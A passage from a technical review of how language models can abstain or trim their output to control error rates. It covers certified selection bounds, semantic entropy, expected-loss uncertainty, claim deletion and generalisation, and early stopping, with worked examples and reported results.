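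The benefit of pseudo-labels is less clear. SGen used a quarter fewer hand labels than the version in the first row, but it answered fewer questions and its error rate was further below the target than necessary. It did choose the scores automatically, which is useful because a poor choice can hurt performance. A pseudo-label version that used sequence probability alone answered only 28% of the questions and could not certify the target. For Alpaca-7B, SGen answered 32% of the questions with 7% errors, again far below the 25% limit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose.

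Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so these coverage figures are out of date. The proof does not depend on how good the generator is.

### Certified selection since SGen

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) simplified the procedure in *COIN*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their method loosens a threshold until the Clopper–Pearson bound would exceed the target, then applies that fixed threshold to every new question. They tested it with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with free-text answers, and CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice. Average error rates on the test questions stayed below the targets, even when only a tenth of the data was used for calibration.

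COIN also kept more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier certified method that trains a separate model to predict correctness and compares each new question with the whole calibration set. At a target of 15% on CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, while conformal alignment kept 49%. On TriviaQA, the gap reached 40 percentage points.

On CommonsenseQA, replacing the Clopper–Pearson bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but always looser, raised the share of correct answers kept from 79% to 92% for one model at a target error rate of 25%. This is surprising because a looser bound can only make the threshold stricter, so that fewer answers are accepted. The scoring probably explains the result, since Wang and colleagues recorded a zero for any run in which the error rate on the test set exceeded the target. The tighter bound brings the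 error rate closer to the target, so chance variation in the test set pushes it over more often. Anyone who needs the observed error rate to stay below a limit in nearly every batch should therefore set the target somewhat lower than the limit.

Computer programs can be labelled more objectively because a machine can run them. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) uses labels from automatically generated unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Fuzzing creates these tests by feeding many varied inputs to a reference solution and recording the outputs. The generated program runs on the same inputs and counts as correct if, with high confidence, it would pass at least a share 1 − α of such tests. The final bound adds an allowance, here 5 percentage points, for programs that pass by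 luck.

The results for GPT-4o, averaged over 50 random splits, depend heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Target | Wrong without abstaining | Wrong among accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

Only APPS is a real test of selection, because GPT-4o already met the target on the other three datasets without abstaining. On APPS, the method roughly halved the error rate but withheld two out of three programs. With exact matching against the reference program, the system accepted almost nothing. With 21 of the dataset's own tests per problem, it accepted 33.9%, so the extra tests from fuzzing made little difference.

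On HumanEval the system rejected five out of six programs, although accepting them all would have stayed within the target. This is probably because the original dataset has only 164 problems. With so few labels, the upper bound lies far above the observed error rate, and the 5-point allowance takes up part of the remaining margin. Even a good generator can therefore lose most of its coverage if the operator has too few labelled answers.

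Selection also cannot supply an answer the generator did not produce. Some methods try to get around this by sampling several answers and returning a set that should contain a correct one. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) point out in *SAFER* that earlier such methods assume that enough samples will always include an acceptable answer. This assumption may be false for open-ended questions, because a model that does not know a fact can keep producing wrong answers indefinitely.

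Their method, SAFER, keeps such questions in the calibration set and counts them as failures. It then searches for the smallest number of samples at which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate falls below a target α. If the maximum number of samples is not enough, the system abstains for that target as a whole, not for a particular question. With a 3% target on TriviaQA and the model OpenChat-3.5, TRON, an earlier method without this safeguard, had a failure rate above 6%, while SAFER stayed within the target.

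SAFER then removes the less probable samples. If a set contained a right answer, the chance that this step removes every right answer is at most β. The two steps together fail with probability at most α + (1 − α)β, which is 14.5% for α = 5% and β = 10%. The measured failure rate at these settings was 13.2% on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. With β at 10%, filtering shrank the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The user still has to find the right answer among five or six, which is less useful than getting a single answer with a certified error rate.

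### What the labels and the guarantee cover

A reference answer stays useful when a new classifier replaces the old one, but a label such as "this answer is wrong" applies to a text that another generator might never produce. Lee and colleagues had to label separate sets of answers for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B. A new prompt or decoding method can also change the answers enough to require new labels. Relabelling mainly takes computing time for tasks with reliable automatic labels, such as code with a reference solution, but where only people can judge the answers, they have to label new ones each time the generator is updated. This can be slow, and Mohri and colleagues report that some of their edits took several minutes each to judge.

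The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted answers. Suppose half of them concern films and have an error rate of 2%, while the other half concern drug doses and have an error rate of 18%. The average is 10%, which meets a 10% target, but someone asking about a dose still faces an 18% error rate. Guarantees for particular groups or single inputs are much harder to obtain.

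The average holds only if future inputs resemble the calibration set. If questions about doses grow to three quarters of the accepted answers, the error rate rises to 14% without any change in the system. The gap that Kamath and colleagues found between SQuAD and unfamiliar sources shows how large this effect can be. A threshold calibrated on SQuAD alone would have been badly wrong for the other sources. Adding questions from a third source to the calibrator's training data raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 53.7% to 56.1%, but gave no guarantee for sources that the calibrator had not seen. Both Lee and colleagues and Wang, Fan and Wang list this dependence on similar data as a limitation of their methods.

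Finally, a certified error rate is the rate of whatever the labelling procedure counts as an error, so mistaken labels can leave the true rate above the target. These procedures differ considerably. On free-text questions, COIN by default accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference, as measured by a language model, is above 0.7, while SAFER sets the limit at 0.6. Jeong and colleagues set α to 0.35 in their main experiments, so a program that fails a quarter of its tests can count as correct. Lee and colleagues marked "released in 2008" as correct where the reference gave the date as December 25, 2008. This is a sensible judgement, but it does not follow from their definition of entailment, because a film released in 2008 need not have come out in December.

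In the decontextualization experiment, one such decision determined most of the result. For 38% of the edits, the added information appeared only in the Wikipedia page's title, not in the passage. Mohri and colleagues counted these edits as right because titles are usually a reliable guide in an encyclopedia, though they noted that titles would be less reliable in a novel. If they had counted these edits as wrong, the generator's error rate would have been 49% instead of 11%, and even a perfect rejector could have accepted only about 54% of the edits at a 5% error rate.

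## The view that answers should be grouped by meaning

Grouping answers by meaning requires no right-or-wrong labels, which take work to collect and apply only to the generator that produced the answers. The system samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats the groups as the set of classes that free text otherwise lacks.

Grouping answers by meaning could restore two of the four assumptions at once. The question about the most populous nation in North America has an unlimited number of possible replies, but a model may give substantial probability to only a few meanings, so a system can compare them all. The groups also behave like a classifier's labels if "means the same as" is an equivalence relation. This requires, above all, transitivity, which means that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Every text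 then belongs to exactly one group, and the probabilities of the groups add up to 1.

The six names for the United States form one group with a probability of 0.90, so Chow's rule with *c* = 0.5 now accepts the answer it rejected when each name counted separately. Grouping can also make a refusal more probable than an answer, since eight wordings of "I don't know" at 0.05 each add up to 0.40, compared with 0.20 for "Canada".

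### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy, which is low when the sampled answers agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question *x*. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
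2. Group the answers by two-way entailment. A language model checks whether each of two answers entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. Each new answer is compared with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if it matches none of them.
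3. Add up the sequence probabilities *P*(*s* | *x*) of the answers *s* in each group *c*, which gives *P*(*c* | *x*), and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are hidden, use the share of samples in each group instead.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*), summing over the groups.

Here is an invented set of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital, using shares as the probabilities:

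| Group | Sampled answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" twice | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" twice, "The capital is Sydney" once | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" once | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Treating the five wordings as five separate answers would give 1.47, which overstates the disagreement.

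Chow's rule uses only the largest share. With *c* = 0.25 it abstains here, because 0.6 is below 0.75. Entropy depends on all the shares, so it can rank questions differently. For example, the answers to one question might split 0.55 to 0.45, while another question has one group at 0.70 and six at 0.05 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.15, so a system that ranks by entropy would answer the first question before the second. But if the shares are accurate, the answer with the largest share has a 45% chance of being wrong on the first question and a 30% chance on the second. Entropy is a sensible measure of disagreement, but the largest share is closer to what the theory requires.

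### How well it ranks answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a 2022 language model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed an average of 1.9 groups when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

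Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, which had an AUROC of 0.69 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training questions, which is an advantage over learned selection functions when the inputs change.

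Later comparisons are more mixed. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 scores in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*. They averaged over several LLM judges because the ranking of the scores changes with the correctness function. Semantic entropy with length normalization was among the best three scores in 56% of the question-answering tests, more often than any other score. Without length normalization, it was among the best three in only 12.5%. The sequence probability of a single greedy answer, which takes much less compute, was among the best three in 38%. Simple scores were often competitive outside question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalization is harmful in nearly all settings, which is hard to reconcile with their question-answering figures.

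Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, used semantic entropy as a baseline for a competing method. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on CoQA and on TriviaQA with and without a supporting passage. At 80% coverage, semantic entropy gave higher accuracy than the entropy of the first answer token in seven of the nine comparisons. Semantic entropy required 16 samples per question, and in five of those seven comparisons the gain was 3 percentage points or less.

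They also found that semantic entropy was exactly zero for most questions, so no threshold could separate those questions from each other. The cause is probably assistant training, which Yang and colleagues found concentrates probability on fewer texts. An operator who wants to answer only the safest third of the questions would need another score to break the ties.

Chow's rule needs the shares to be calibrated, not just good at ranking. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which have had no assistant training, are "remarkably calibrated" at the level of meaning, although they are trained only to predict the next token. This result applies to a specific notion of calibration based on sampling.

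The shares also change with the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. If a single token decides which city the model names, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With *c* = 0.25, the system would abstain at a temperature of 1 but answer "Canberra" at 0.5, although the model and the question are the same.

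### Answers that are neither the same nor different

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers compared. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a few mistakes can break transitivity. Suppose four of ten samples give a crowd's size as "3,500", three give "about 3,500" and three give "3,520". The entailment model accepts "about 3,500" as equivalent to each of the others but treats "3,500" and "3,520" as different. If "about 3,500" comes first, all ten answers join its group. If "3,500" comes first, the samples split seven to three. With *c* = 0.25, the system answers in the first case and abstains in the second, only because the samples came in a different order.

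The number of groups can also depend heavily on how strict the test is. Manchingal and colleagues grouped the same candidate answers to 500 CoQA questions in several ways. A similarity threshold of 0.5 produced an average of 1.46 groups per question, and a threshold of 0.8 produced 3.22.

Sometimes neither grouping two answers nor separating them is right, because whether their difference matters depends on why someone is asking. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. LLaMA 2 Chat sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as unreliable.

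Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, give another example. A model may be confident in an answer but support it with different facts each time. Few of its replies entail each other, so semantic entropy is as high as if the model were completely uncertain of the answer.

### Uncertainty as the smallest expected loss

Wang and Holmes replace the groups with a measure of similarity between texts. The designer chooses a loss *r*(*y*′, *y*), which is the harm done by giving the answer *y*′ when *y* is the correct one. It is small when the two texts are similar in the ways that matter for the task. The model's own distribution serves as the belief about what the correct answer might be. The uncertainty for the input *x* is then the smallest expected loss that any available answer can achieve:

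*R*(*x*) = min over *y*′ of E[*r*(*y*′, *y*)], with *y* drawn from the model.

In practice, the candidates *y*′ can be sampled answers, with further samples used in place of *y*. The answer that achieves the minimum is then the one that most resembles the other samples on average. Eikema and Aziz tried this selection rule for translation.

Chow's rule is a special case of answering when *R*(*x*) ≤ *c*. With a fixed list of labels and the 0–1 loss, *R*(*x*) is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely label. If *r* is 0 between texts that are equivalent and 1 between texts that are not, the result is Chow's rule with meanings as the labels. In the Australian example, *R*(*x*) is 0.4.

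A graded loss can change whether a system answers. Imagine that five of ten samples say "1 October 1998", four say "1998" and one says "1999". If each answer forms its own group, the smallest expected loss is 0.5, so a system with *c* = 0.25 abstains. If the designer sets the loss for confusing the full date with the year at only 0.1, the expected loss of "1 October 1998" falls to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14, and the system answers. A loss that compares only the direct answers, not the supporting facts, would handle the other example in the same way.

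The formula can also score a particular answer. A system that shows a single random sample should use that sample's expected loss, which in the Australian example is 0.4 for "Canberra" and 0.7 for "Sydney". Semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever city the system names.

Calibration also no longer requires right-or-wrong labels. If the predicted loss for a set of questions is 0.14, the average loss against the reference answers should be 0.14 too. Wang and Holmes measured the gap between predicted and actual loss on five question-answering datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to rate similarity. Their score was generally better calibrated than scores obtained by asking the model whether its answer was true or how confident it was, except on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Instruction tuning made one large Llama model only slightly less calibrated by this measure, again except on TruthfulQA.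 Earlier work had found a much larger deterioration in the calibration of token probabilities.

Passing a question on does not always help when its expected loss is high. Wang and Holmes tested this on translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, using a prompt with four worked examples and a more expensive one with 128. Sending the sentences with the highest expected loss to the longer prompt was not always better than choosing at random, since extra examples cannot remove every kind of uncertainty. Choosing sentences by how much the loss was likely to fall was consistently better than random with two GPT models. In Chow's terms, the cost of abstaining here includes the loss that remains after the longer prompt, so it differs from one sentence to the next.

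The main drawback of this generality is that someone has to choose the loss. Changing the loss changes the answer, the uncertainty and possibly the decision to abstain. The calculation also still relies on the model's own probabilities.

### Meanings that the samples miss

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of that belief. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent from all ten, and one with a probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance. Even if all ten samples agree, the true probability of their meaning could be as low as 0.74 at the usual 95% confidence level, just under the 0.75 that Chow's rule requires when *c* = 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough to rank questions well, but comparing a meaning's share of the samples with a fixed threshold can take more.

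Manchingal and colleagues replace random sampling with a search that tracks the probability it has not explored. They fine-tuned five variants of the same model on the same data with different training settings. The search generates the more probable answers and records the probability that each variant assigns to them. The remaining probability for each variant is its unexplored mass. The variants then classify which answers mean the same thing, and answers are grouped together only if all five variants classify them as equivalent.

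Each meaning gets a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the smallest probability that any variant gives it. The upper is the largest that any variant gives it after adding that variant's unexplored mass, as if every unwritten answer had this meaning. The system commits to a meaning if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative and is at least as large as the biggest unexplored mass. Otherwise it presents all the meanings it cannot rule out. Manchingal and colleagues call this credal semantic commitment, after the credal set, a set of probability distributions all considered plausible.

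One of their examples asks what families make for the festival of Diwali. The probability of "special" as the first token ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across the variants, mostly because some gave more probability to "Special" with a capital. The search found five answers, such as "special food" and "special holiday meals", and every variant classified them as equivalent. Their combined probability was at least 0.776 under each variant, leaving at most 0.224 for unexplored answers. The system therefore gave this shared answer, which was correct.

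The rule has no threshold to set, so it determines its own coverage. These are the ranges across the three models, with 250 questions in each test:

| Questions | Answered | Right among answered | Right if all were answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The accuracy of 100% in the last row comes from two models that each answered only three questions. Coverage fell so sharply because one variant wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals, which led the search to leave about 80% of the probability unexplored. Differences in how an answer is written can therefore cause needless abstention even in a method that groups answers by meaning.

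When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the CoQA passages with wrong ones, the share of questions answered fell to between 4% and 8%. This is useful because an ordinary threshold might need retuning when the evidence becomes unreliable.

Although the rule has no explicit threshold, in practice it is Chow's rule with *c* = 0.5, applied to the most pessimistic variant. If the lower probability of a meaning is above one half, every variant gives less than one half to everything else, including the unexplored answers, so the system always commits. It can also commit below one half if the alternatives are sufficiently divided, but this happened for only 9 of 2,250 questions. A threshold of one half suits a task in which a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Where errors are worse than that, the operator has to specify how much worse, and Manchingal and colleagues provide a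 version of the rule for this purpose. When a wrong answer was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good (*c* = 0.2), Llama answered 16% of the CoQA questions and got all of them right.

Ranking questions by the lower probability gave accuracy up to 19 percentage points higher at 80% coverage than ranking them by semantic entropy. Most of that gain probably comes from fine-tuning, because the five variants were fine-tuned on each dataset and the model used for the semantic entropy scores was not. In the test with the 19-point gap, the credal method reached 91.5% accuracy, and averaging the same five variants reached 92%.

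### Errors that the model repeats

If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten sampled answers may be Sydney. The semantic entropy and the smallest expected loss are then both zero, because both measures compare the model's answers only with each other. Drawing more samples would not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and aim only to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Using several variants of the model helps only partly, since they can share its mistakes.

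How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a major source of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect consistent mistakes. But their models date from 2023, and they withheld the supporting passages to induce more confabulations. The results on TruthfulQA suggest that shared misconceptions are a more serious problem for some kinds of questions.

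Right-or-wrong labels reveal repeated errors, and an operator can use them to calibrate a threshold on agreement between samples, as Lee and colleagues did with their self-consistency score. But the labels cannot improve how the score ranks answers. Suppose the samples agree completely on 60 of 100 questions, and six of those unanimous answers are wrong. Even the strictest threshold then has a 10% error rate among the answers it accepts, so the operator cannot certify a 5% target without a different score.

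## The view that the unit should be the claim, not the whole answer

Labelling answers and grouping them by meaning both lead to a single decision about the whole text. This suits a reply such as "Canberra", but a biography written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contains about 50 separate claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the biography has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.25 would withhold all of it, including the 49 or so correct claims.

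Some researchers, including Ran El-Yaniv, a founder of selective classification theory, consider accepting or rejecting a whole answer too coarse. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose a separate decision for each atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information. A system can delete a doubtful claim or replace it with a vaguer one. Other researchers let the system stop writing partway. In each case, coverage becomes the share of content kept rather than the share of questions answered.

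### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed the deletion method, which they call conformal factuality. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer, and a second prompt splits the answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most promising score came from sampling five more answers and counting how many of them support the claim.
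3. For every question in a calibration set, people mark each claim right or wrong. The question's safe threshold is the lowest one that removes all the wrong claims, so it lies just above the highest-scoring wrong claim.
4. The system sorts the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

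With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, the system picks the eighth-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its own safe threshold is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine calibration thresholds is therefore 8/10. In general,

P(no wrong claim remains) ≥ 1 − α,

and the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(*n* + 1). This argument is an application of a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Like SGen's bound, it holds even if the confidence scores are poor.

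Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as right if the reference knowledge entails it. In SGen, Lee and colleagues instead require the answer to entail the reference. Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is right for Mohri and Hashimoto because it follows from the reference, but wrong under SGen's definition because it does not imply the farm. A text with no claims is always right under the first definition, so abstention is the last in a series of shorter and shorter answers.

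The researchers tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. On biography requests from the FActScore benchmark, only about a quarter of GPT-4's answers contained no wrong claims. Deleting around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. A system that accepts or rejects whole biographies could keep at most 31% of them at the same error rate, even with a perfect ranking. This comparison is probably the best evidence for working with claims. On Natural Questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a similar gain required deleting only a tenth of them.

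The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold could easily end up with 71% error-free answers when the target was 80%. SGen guards against an unlucky calibration set through its parameter δ.

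### Guarantees for different questions and for steps in an argument

As with SGen, the average can hide a higher error rate for some questions, such as those about obscure people. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, describe two responses. Liu and Wu (2024) provide guarantees within groups of questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the guaranteed level vary with the question, so the system can give a weaker guarantee instead of deleting most of an answer. It might guarantee 90% for a famous person and 70% for an obscure one, and keep most of the claims about both.

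Guarantees for groups require more labels. If an operator calibrates each group separately, a 95% target requires at least 19 labelled questions per group, because with fewer, the position in step 4 exceeds *n*. A guarantee whose level varies is useful only if the reader sees which level applies.

Deleting claims one by one also assumes that each claim can stand alone, which is rarely true of a mathematical argument. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe a problem about points on a line. GPT-4's solution first calculates the slope as −3/2, then as −9/(*p* − 2), and then sets "these" equal to find *p*. Conformal factuality deleted a wrong value later in the solution, but it also deleted the second expression for the slope. Every remaining step was true, but "these" now referred to an expression that was no longer there.

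Coherent factuality, a stricter standard, requires each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o generates a graph of which steps rely on which. At any threshold, the system removes the steps with poor scores, then every step that relies on any of them. Calibration works as before, except that people judge whether the whole surviving argument holds together. The lower bound of 1 − α does not depend on the quality of the graphs, though a poor graph can make the system delete more than it needs to.

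On MATH problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps. Deleting claims independently missed the coherent factuality targets. Coherent fragments were also more useful to the model. GPT-4's original solutions had an error rate of 28%. When asked to fill in the gaps in the filtered solutions, GPT-4 had an error rate of 10% with coherent filtering and 26% with independent filtering, both at α = 0.05. At α = 0.10, the rates were 11% and 17%.

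How well the repair works depends on the subject. GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because most facts about a person's life do not derive from one another.

### Making a claim less specific

Deleting a claim discards everything in it, even if only one detail is doubtful. Image classifiers whose labels form a tree can avoid this through hierarchical selective classification, which lets a system that is unsure of a dog's breed fall back from "golden retriever" to "dog" instead of abstaining. Suppose the posterior is 0.5 for golden retriever, 0.4 for Labrador and 0.1 for cat. With *c* = 0.25, Chow's rule rejects the picture because none of the three reaches 0.75, but "dog" has a probability of 0.9.

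Free text has no ready-made tree of labels. In Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, the language model therefore writes one branch of such a tree for each doubtful claim. The method has four stages:

1. *Generation.* The model answers the prompt.
2. *Atomization.* The same model splits its answer into atomic claims, each with one entity and one fact about it.
3. *Abstraction.* The model states its confidence in every claim on a scale from 0 to 100. For each claim below a threshold θ, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each. The system selects the most specific version whose confidence is above θ.
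4. *Reconstruction.* The model combines the selected versions into a fluent text.

Each version should follow logically from the one before. The researchers checked 582 of these steps by hand and found that 96% were valid.

One of their examples of a sentence with several claims is "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". Suppose the model is 99% confident of her nationality, 99% confident of her profession and 70% confident of the date, and θ is 85. Its less specific versions of the date are "July 1897" at 78%, "1897" at 90% and "the 1890s" at 97%, so the system selects "1897". If these invented confidences are accurate, the options compare as follows:

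| Decision about the date | Resulting text | Expected share of wrong claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897 | 11% | 100% |
| Delete | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator | 1% | 44% |
| Generalise | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897 | 4% | 71% |

Deletion is the safest option that leaves any text, but generalising preserves much more of the content. If the errors were independent, the whole sentence would have about a 69% chance of being right. With *c* = 0.25, a system that could only accept or reject the whole sentence would reject it.

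### Measuring risk and information

Goren and colleagues define coverage as the information in the final text divided by the information in the original. They measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down the possible entities:

*I*(claim) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

The counts come from Wikidata, a free database of facts about real-world entities. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" carries none. The Earhart table uses invented counts: 1,000,000 Americans (0.15 units), 20,000 aviators (0.39), 160 people with her exact date of birth (0.69) and 60,000 born in 1897 (0.33). Generalising her date of birth to the year therefore keeps 0.87 of the original 1.23 units.

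Risk is the share of claims in the text that lack support. This measure is more lenient than conformal factuality, in which one wrong claim makes the whole output wrong. A text with 50 claims and a risk of 4% contains two unsupported ones.

A fact-checking agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b searches Wikipedia for evidence on each claim. It labels a claim unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or the agent finds no support for it, so a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as an error. The researchers compared the agent's labels with their own for 500 claims of varying detail, 45% of which were wrong. Of the claims the agent labelled supported, 92.2% were correct, and it labelled 90.5% of all the correct claims supported.

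These figures imply that the agent marked about 21 wrong claims as right and about 26 right ones as wrong. These mistakes nearly cancel out in this sample, but they would not in a more accurate text. If only 5% of the claims were wrong and the agent made mistakes at the same rates, it would estimate the risk at about 14%, so it may make the most accurate texts look worse than they are.

### Results on five models

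Goren and colleagues used 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 questions on 38 subjects from another benchmark, LongFact. They compared Selective Abstraction with deleting claims below a confidence threshold. The table shows the AURC, multiplied by 100:

| Model | FActScore, deletion | FActScore, abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
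| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstraction was better than deletion in all ten comparisons, by 9.9% to 35.61%. The largest relative gain was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where deletion already had a low AURC. The largest absolute gain was for gpt-oss-120b, which made many more errors.

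Most of the benefit may come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them, with or without a series of versions. The researchers also tried letting the model revise each doubtful claim freely. Selective Abstraction improved on this by an average of 7% on FActScore and 8% on LongFact, though the two methods were practically tied for gpt-oss-120b on FActScore. Asking a model to revise its whole answer worked less well, with risk at the same coverage averaging 11 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on FActScore and 4 points higher on LongFact.

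For gpt-oss-120b on FActScore, the model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect original claims better than its token probabilities did. The AUROC was 0.74 with stated confidence and 0.69 with the best score based on token probabilities. When both methods used the token-probability score, abstraction still had a 27% lower AURC than deletion, so its advantage does not depend on stated confidence.

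With low reasoning effort, the extra steps in Selective Abstraction increased the average time gpt-oss-120b needed to write a biography from 109 to 281 seconds. At θ = 80, the method reduced the risk from 81% to 64% and kept 76% of the information. Raising the reasoning effort instead took 231 seconds and lowered the risk only to 79%.

### Stopping partway through

Selective Abstraction edits a finished text. A system can also monitor a text as the model writes it and stop when an error seems likely. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network that takes the model's attention patterns as input. These patterns record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The user sees only the text written before the monitor's confidence falls below a threshold.

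Coverage then has two meanings. Token coverage is the average fraction of each response that reaches the user, while full-response coverage is the share of responses that arrive complete. Suppose a model would write two responses of ten tokens each. The system delivers the first in full, including one false token, and stops the second after four correct tokens. Token coverage is 70% and full-response coverage is 50%. Selective risk is the false content delivered divided by all content delivered, both measured as fractions of each response so that responses count equally. Here it is 0.1/1.4, or about 7%.

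Across 18 combinations of models and tasks, the better version of LEMON averaged an AURC of 8.9, against 12.3 for a score based on token probability (both multiplied by 100). With Llama-2-13B on one question-answering task, stopping early reduced the rate of unsupported content by more than 43% at 90% token coverage, and 73% of responses were delivered in full. The monitored models date from 2023 and 2024, but the monitor had not trained on the model it was tested on, so it may also work on newer models.

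Stopping saves computing time but is less precise than deletion. If a birth date in the first sentence is doubtful, the reader loses the rest of the biography, and the Earhart sentence would end at "born on". Token coverage also gives every word equal weight, so "was" counts as much as "1897".

Stopping early makes more sense when only the final answer matters. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study models that reason at length before answering a maths problem. They assign a reward of 1 to a correct final answer, 0 to a wrong one and *r* to abstaining. After each token, the system estimates the chance that the final answer will be right and stops if this chance is below *r*. This applies Chow's rule, with *r* = 1 − *c*, repeatedly during a single response. The system still abstains on the whole answer, but it can do so before the response is finished.

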